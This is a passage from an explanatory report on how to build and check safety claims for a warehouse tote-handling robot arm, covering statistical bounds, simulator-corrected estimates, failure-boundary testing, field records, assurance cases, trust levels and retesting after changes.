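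That calculation covers only the effect of one job on the next. If somebody mounted the camera crooked before the shift, all 480 jobs share the problem, and more data from that shift would not show how the robot performs with a straight camera. *HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore recommends treating each run as one observation or explicitly modelling the dependence within it, and notes that the usual statistical corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs. Sequential tests need the same care. For the tote robot, twenty shifts on different days, each with a fresh setup, would give much better evidence of its success rate than one run with the same total number of jobs.

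Harmful events can cluster too. Suppose a fault such as a smeared lens typically causes five harmful contacts before anyone fixes it. Running for 30,000 hours without a harmful contact then puts an upper bound of one per 10,000 hours on the rate of smeared lenses, but harmful contacts could still occur at a rate of five per 10,000 hours. Staff can reduce this problem by stopping the robot after any harmful contact until they find the cause.

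Even independent trials support a bound only for the conditions in which they took place. If 10% of the 30,000 hours were night shifts, the robots have worked 3,000 hours at night, and a clean record supports a night-time bound of only one harmful contact per 1,000 hours. If the seller updates the policy every 30 days, ten robots collect 7,200 hours with each version. Without an argument that the updates didn't change the risk, the clean record supports a bound of only one harmful contact per 2,400 hours for the version now in use.

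The choice of site matters in the same way. Suppose one warehouse in five has a layout that makes the robot dangerous, for example because workers step out from behind a pillar. If all ten robots run in one randomly chosen warehouse, the test has an 80% chance of missing the problem, however long it runs. With one robot in each of ten warehouses, the chance that none of them has that layout falls to 11%. But each robot would then work only 3,000 hours, and if the dangerous layout caused one harmful contact per 10,000 hours, a robot in such a warehouse would still have a 74% chance of finishing the test without hurting anyone.

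## Turning tests, simulation and field records into a deployment claim

Few sellers of a new robot can show 30,000 harm-free hours near people, let alone across enough sites. A claim about the tote robot will therefore combine a limited number of real trials with simulated ones, records from robots already at work, and arguments about the design. The seller has to show what each kind of evidence supports and that they don't all miss the same problems.

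### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A simulator can run thousands of jobs overnight, but its success rate may be wrong for the real robot because it models friction, lighting or the gripper badly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, show how to measure this error and correct for it. The tester runs a small number of jobs twice, once on the real robot and once in a simulated copy of the same scene, and then runs many more in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real average score is

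$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

where $f_j$ is the score in each of the *N* extra simulated jobs, and $Y_i$ and $f_i$ are the real and simulated scores in paired job *i*. The first term is the simulator's average, and the second corrects it by the average error in the paired jobs.

Suppose the real tote robot succeeds in 91 of 100 paired jobs, the simulated one succeeds in 94 of them, and the simulator gives 95% over 10,000 extra jobs. The corrected estimate is 95% minus 3 points, or 92%. Its precision depends on whether the simulator fails on the same jobs as the robot. If *N* is large, the *n* pairs are worth about

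$$n\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}$$

real trials. The same totals can hide very different simulators:

| Result in 100 paired jobs | Simulator that fails on similar jobs | Simulator that fails on other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 5 | 0 |
| Only the real robot fails | 4 | 9 |
| Only the simulated robot fails | 1 | 6 |
| Corrected estimate | 92% | 92% |
| Worth this many real trials | 167 | 55 |

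With the second simulator, the tester would get a more precise answer by ignoring the simulation and using the 100 real trials alone.

Badithela and colleagues found both outcomes on a real arm, using 60 paired trials each time. They tested one policy, trained only to pick up a tomato, on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Real and simulated scores correlated at about 0.7, and adding 700 simulated trials reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. But when they kept only the three easier starting positions, π0's average real score rose to 0.98 out of 1, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. The variance was 0.014 for the real scores and 0.029 for the differences between paired real and simulated scores, so by the formula above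 the 60 pairs gave only as much precision as about 29 real trials.

This is a problem for safety claims because a good robot has few failures to compare with the simulator's predictions. Suppose neither the real nor the simulated tote robot makes a harmful contact in 100 paired jobs. The correction is then zero, but by the zero-event rule the real robot could still cause harm in up to 3% of jobs without the simulator predicting it. That is 18,000 times the agreed bound, and running another million simulated jobs would not reduce the 3% figure.

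The method also requires the paired and extra jobs to come from the same mix. In these experiments, the paired objects were copies of real ones, and the extra objects came from existing collections of 3D models. π0's simulated score averaged 0.820 on the copies and 0.772 on the extra objects, so the extra ones may have been harder. A tester of the tote robot can avoid this problem by drawing one list of jobs from the site's records, simulating all of them, and running a random subset on the real robot too.

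### Finding the edge of reliable operation

Simulation is often more useful for finding the conditions in which a robot starts to fail. A run in which the robot was almost certain to succeed gives little information about those conditions. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) therefore runs simulated tests in two stages, using a scripted program that picks up and places objects.

The first stage spreads 20,000 runs evenly over two robot arms and a wide range of conditions, including the object's weight, size and friction, and the number of obstacles. For one arm, a Franka Panda with a two-fingered gripper, Kim then divides the range of each measured condition into ten parts and keeps those in which 30% to 70% of runs succeeded. The second stage adds 10,000 runs where the kept ranges overlap. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

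The result is an estimate of the boundary at which the Franka arm succeeds half the time. For an object with a mass of *m* kilograms, the friction it needs is

$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419m}{3.691-1.400m}$$

This gives 0.43 for a 0.1-kilogram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram one. The paper gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match its own formula. Above about 1.4 kilograms, the formula predicts a success rate below 50% even at the highest friction tested.

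Kim also fitted a model that predicts failure from the conditions. Given one failed run and one successful run, it assigned the higher risk to the failed one 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a model fitted to the first stage only. The better model was fitted to twice as many runs from that arm, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from choosing runs near the boundary.

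A boundary like this is useful for deciding where to test next, but it is a poor operating limit. Kim suggests using the Franka arm only for objects with friction above 0.49, where it succeeds in about half of runs. A tote robot that dropped half its crates would be useless, so its limits would have to lie much further inside the boundary. The test's overall success rate doesn't apply to a workplace either, since it rose from 33.3% in the Franka arm's first stage to 63.9% in its second only because the conditions changed.

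Kim reports that GR00T N1.6, a learned policy, succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO Spatial episodes but in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another simulator. Kim says in one place that the conditions were otherwise identical, but elsewhere lists differences in object shapes, layouts and cameras as well as in physics and graphics, so the test can't show that the change of simulator caused the failures. The scripted program completed all 68 scenarios, which shows that they were possible but doesn't rule out a faulty connection between the learned policies and the simulator. The result is still a reason not to assume that a score from one simulator will hold in another, or in a real loading bay.

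### Simulators that generate video

Building an accurate simulation of a workplace takes a lot of work. A newer approach is to train a model on videos of robots and people handling objects, then use it to generate a video of what a given series of movements would do. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model on six policies from RoboArena. In each of 90 sessions per policy, the model received the first camera image and the policy's movements and generated the rest of the video. GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

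The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, and their average error was only 2.41 percentage points. The correlation alone would be weak evidence of accuracy, because a simulator that overestimated every success rate by 20 points would have a correlation of 1. The model also reproduced the policies' ranking almost exactly. This is an impressive result for choosing between policies, though it covers only six of them.

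The comparison does not validate estimates of rare harm. Its average error of 2.41 percentage points is about 24,000 jobs per million, while the tote robot's bound allows 1.7 harmful contacts per million. A robot exactly at that bound would have less than one chance in 1,000 of making even one harmful contact in 540 sessions, so the comparison could hardly test whether the model predicts such events. It also scored only task success. A generated video contains no force measurements, and a judge who sees a crate land in the right place may be unable to tell how hard the arm pressed on something along the way.

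Errors in individual sessions can also cancel out. If the model wrongly predicts success in five sessions and failure in five others, its predicted success rate is exactly right even though ten predictions are wrong. For a safety claim, the tester needs to know which sessions the model gets wrong and whether it tends to miss the dangerous ones.

Models that generate robot videos are trained mostly on successful attempts, so they tend to show success. One model showed a cup hanging in the air after the gripper had let go. Tu and colleagues reduced this tendency by altering the movements from successful attempts, then rewarding the model for videos that followed the altered movements and were physically plausible. After this training, the model showed the cup falling, and its videos were almost as accurate for failed attempts as for successful ones. But a plausible fall isn't necessarily the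 correct one, and a few centimetres can determine whether a tote lands on the floor or on someone's foot.

The test also used movements that a policy had already chosen, so it shows how well the model predicts their consequences, but not how the policy would react to the generated images. To replace real trials, a tester would have to let the policy respond to each new image, and errors could then build up in both the model's images and the policy's movements.

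### What field records add

Records from working robots include causes of harm that nobody thought to simulate, but no tester controls the conditions the robots work in. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

Suppose the seller's existing tote robots have worked 30,000 hours at other warehouses without a recorded harmful contact. This is just enough to support the agreed bound of one per 10,000 hours if people were within the arm's reach as often as they will be in the buyer's warehouse and staff reported every contact. But suppose people were within reach during only a tenth of those hours, and will be within reach half the time at the new site. The record then covers 3,000 relevant hours and supports a bound of one harmful contact per 2,000 operating hours there. If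 staff also reported only half of all contacts, the bound becomes one per 1,000 hours, ten times the agreed rate.

The survey therefore recommends that companies record near misses, unsafe successes, repeated retries and human corrections as well as accidents. Each entry should identify the software version and hardware, and include both the action the policy proposed and the one the robot carried out. Without both actions, a log from a robot whose safety filter overrides the policy ten times an hour could look the same as one from a robot whose filter never needs to.

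Field records also let evaluators compare a robot with people doing the same job. If workers who move totes by hand have one injury per 5,000 hours and the robot causes one per 10,000, the robot appears twice as safe. This comparison holds only if both records cover the same kinds of injury, come from similar loading bays and omit about the same share of events.

Even a fair comparison can miss a repeated violation. Suppose the arm must stay still whenever the gate to the loading bay is open, but a software error makes it ignore one of the gate's sensors. If workers rarely use that gate, the injury rate may stay low for years. Yet the arm will break the rule every time somebody opens the gate, and so will every other robot with the same software. The buyer should treat this as a defect and require a fix, even if the average injury rate is low.

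### An assurance case for the tote robot

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a bounded claim to its evidence and assumptions. It starts with one top-level claim, which the writer divides into smaller claims that somebody can check. For the tote robot, the top-level claim might be:

> With policy version 4.2, the standard gripper and closed totes of up to 10 kilograms, the arm in bay 3 completes at least 97% of jobs without breaking a safety requirement. It makes at most one harmful contact per 10,000 operating hours.

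The operating boundary would add that trained staff may work at the conveyor, that a named supervisor is on call, and that the claim excludes torn totes, visitors and maintenance. The rest of the case might look like this, again with invented results:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The arm completes at least 97% of jobs safely | 20 shifts with separate setups, averaging 98%, with the lower end of the interval above 97% | The tested shifts had a typical mix of totes |
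| The policy makes at most one dangerous movement per 100 hours | 370 hours with moving dummies and no dangerous movement | The dummies moved as workers do |
| The protective stop catches at least 99 in 100 dangerous movements | 370 successful stops in a row | The tested movements resembled the policy's real mistakes |
| The policy and the stop fail for unrelated reasons | Separate sensors and power supplies, and fault tests on both | Nobody has overlooked a shared cause |
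| The robot works only within its boundary | A load sensor, a check of the gripper's identity and a daily camera inspection | Staff carry out the inspection |

The weakest assumption is again that the policy and the stop fail independently. Suppose one dangerous movement in 20 has a cause that also disables the stop, such as a power surge. The stop then fails in all of those cases and in 1% of the rest, or about 6% in total. At one dangerous movement per 100 hours, a harmful contact would occur about every 1,700 hours, which is about six times as often as the bound allows.

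The case also has no margin, because the limits on the policy and the stop use up the whole bound. The seller could aim for a stop that misses at most one dangerous movement in 200, which would leave room for shared causes in about one in 200. Supporting that miss rate would take about 740 successful stops in a row. Alternatively, the seller could keep people out of the arm's reach until there is better evidence.

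The survey warns against pooling different kinds of evidence into one score. A formal proof depends on its model, a statistical estimate depends on its sample, a test depends on the scenarios it covered, and a field record depends on exposure and reporting. The tote robot's 370 hours with dummies plus 10,000 simulated hours are not equivalent to 10,370 hours beside people. Combining the two figures requires an argument about what each kind of testing could have detected.

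A well-organised case can still be wrong, particularly when the seller writes it. A useful review therefore looks for facts that would make the claim false. The buyer might ask when somebody last found both safety systems disabled at once, and then check the maintenance log for examples.

### Levels T0 to T5

The survey proposes six levels for describing how strong a claim is:

| Level | Label | What the evidence supports |
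|---|---|---|
| T0 | No trustworthiness | No claim yet, only prototypes or selected demonstrations |
| T1 | Constrained | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour under independent physical limits and constant supervision |
| T2 | Partial | Some autonomous skills, with monitoring and a person ready to take over |
| T3 | Conditional | A whole job under tested conditions, including recovery from specified problems or a timely request for help |
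| T4 | High | Several tasks or combinations of skills, with foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
| T5 | Sustained | A claim that a controlled process keeps valid as software, tasks and sites change |

A level applies to a particular robot, job and workplace, so the same machine can have different levels in different places. Assessors consider five dimensions: capability, safety, the dependability of the hardware and control system, the evidence, and how the owner manages the robot in use. The overall level can't be higher than that of the least well-supported dimension that matters for safety.

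The tote robot would aim for T3, whose example in the survey is a warehouse robot that picks and places specified objects. If it met that standard on four dimensions but updates went live without any retesting, its management in use would hold the whole claim below T3. A weighted average would not have this effect. *ROBOGATE*, for instance, also calculates a score out of 100, and GR00T N1.6 received 49 for completing none of the 68 scenarios, because it hit nothing and finished quickly. (Kim's separate pass mark requires a robot to meet all five of its thresholds, so GR00T would still fail.)

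Most of the long factory runs described earlier would probably count as T0 on the published evidence, because the companies did not report interventions or unsafe behaviour in enough detail. They may have better evidence that they haven't published.

The levels have serious limits as a tool for buyers. Like the rest of the survey, they set no numerical thresholds, so one assessor could accept the tote robot's 370 hours with dummies while another demanded ten times as many. The survey reports no test of whether assessors would agree, and it states that the scale is not a certification scheme. Separate standards for each industry would have to set those thresholds.

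The scale also combines how much a robot does with how strong the evidence is that it is safe. The definition of T4 refers to several tasks or combinations of skills, but the survey says elsewhere that a narrow industrial system could reach T4 after extensive validation. An assessor who followed the definition strictly might rate a single-task machine with an excellent safety record below T4. A higher level also does not mean less risk to people, because a T1 arm in a locked cage may be far less dangerous than a T3 arm beside a busy conveyor.

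### What to retest after a change

A claim can stop being valid without any visible failure. The survey lists changes that call for a fresh look, including new models, firmware, sensors, tools, payloads, networks, tasks and users. It recommends working out which parts of the argument each change affects, instead of either repeating everything or assuming that nothing has changed. For the tote robot, the result might be:

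| Change | Evidence that may still apply | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New policy version | Brakes, stopping distance and the independent protective stop's hardware | Dangerous movements, safe success, recovery, and any safety filter with the new policy |
| New gripper | Person detection and network tests | Payload, stopping distance, contact pressure, dropped totes and the policy's handling of the gripper |
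| New site | Tests of the arm's brakes and motors with the same load | Workers' routes, lighting, camera positions, the mix of totes and staff training |
| Recalibrated camera | Brakes and gripper strength | Accuracy of movement, safe success, and person detection if it uses that camera |

A better average score is not enough to justify an update. A new policy could raise success from 97% to 99% by moving the robot faster, which would also make it hit people harder in a collision.

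Earlier hours can sometimes keep part of their value. Suppose the seller can show that the new version's rate of harmful contact is at most *r* times the old version's. If neither version has made a harmful contact, the combined record is worth at least

$$T_{\text{new}}+\frac{T_{\text{old}}}{r}$$

hours of testing the new one, where each *T* is the number of hours that version has worked. With 30,000 old hours and *r* equal to 3, the old record counts as 10,000 hours, and the new version needs another 20,000 to support the same bound. If the seller has no defensible value for *r*, the old hours count for nothing in this calculation.

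That value is hard to find. Running both versions on the same recorded scenes can reveal new mistakes, but it can't establish the ratio of their harm rates when neither has harmed anyone. The argument is much stronger for a small change with a clear effect, such as a lower speed limit, than for retraining the whole policy. Replacing the gripper pads with an identical set may need only a short check.

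Buyers can also build some of these checks into daily operation. They could set the robot not to start if its gripper or software version doesn't match the assurance case. While the robot works, the supervisor can watch for longer job times, more retries or more frequent safety-filter interventions. The survey treats such trends as possible signs of a shrinking safety margin, even if no single event counts as a failure.

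### How people read success rates

Finally, the claim has to make sense to the people who will work with the robot. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 for incomplete or unreliable answers. Participants judged whether they would want a robot to do household tasks such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator. They saw different combinations of the robot's success rate on the task, its success rate on a similar task, and a description of how it might fail at either. After each judgement, they watched a video of an attempt.

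Participants trusted the robot more when its success rates were higher, but they may not have read the numbers accurately. In the cases where they were most confident that the robot would succeed, its stated success rate averaged only about 76%. At that rate, the tote robot would fail about 115 times in a shift.

Seeing the success rate for the task also improved people's predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. But the tasks had an average success rate of about 66%, so somebody who predicted success every time would have done slightly better. The researchers inferred these predictions from confidence ratings and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, so the true accuracy might be higher.

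Most participants found each kind of information useful: 79% for the success rate on the task, 84% for the success rate on a similar task, 63% for descriptions of failure on the task, and 71% for descriptions of failure on a similar task. The failure descriptions didn't make people more comfortable with the robot, but they made people feel better able to judge it. For example, a warning that a robot might drop a vase can make someone less comfortable and still help them decide where to stand.

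Participants also asked how fast the robot was, how badly it might fail, whether it could recover, and how well it would work in another home. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf. One wanted to know whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone", and another worried about a can landing on a ceramic floor. These were mostly judgements about kitchen chores by people who were not buying a robot, so a warehouse manager may interpret the figures differently. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers routinely report common and worst-case failures.

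A notice beside the conveyor could do this for the tote robot. It might say that the arm fails about 14 times in a shift, usually by leaving a tote on the pallet, and that in its worst failure in testing it dropped a full tote half a metre from the conveyor. It should also tell staff where to stand, which totes to keep away from the arm, and whom to call if somebody has changed the gripper.
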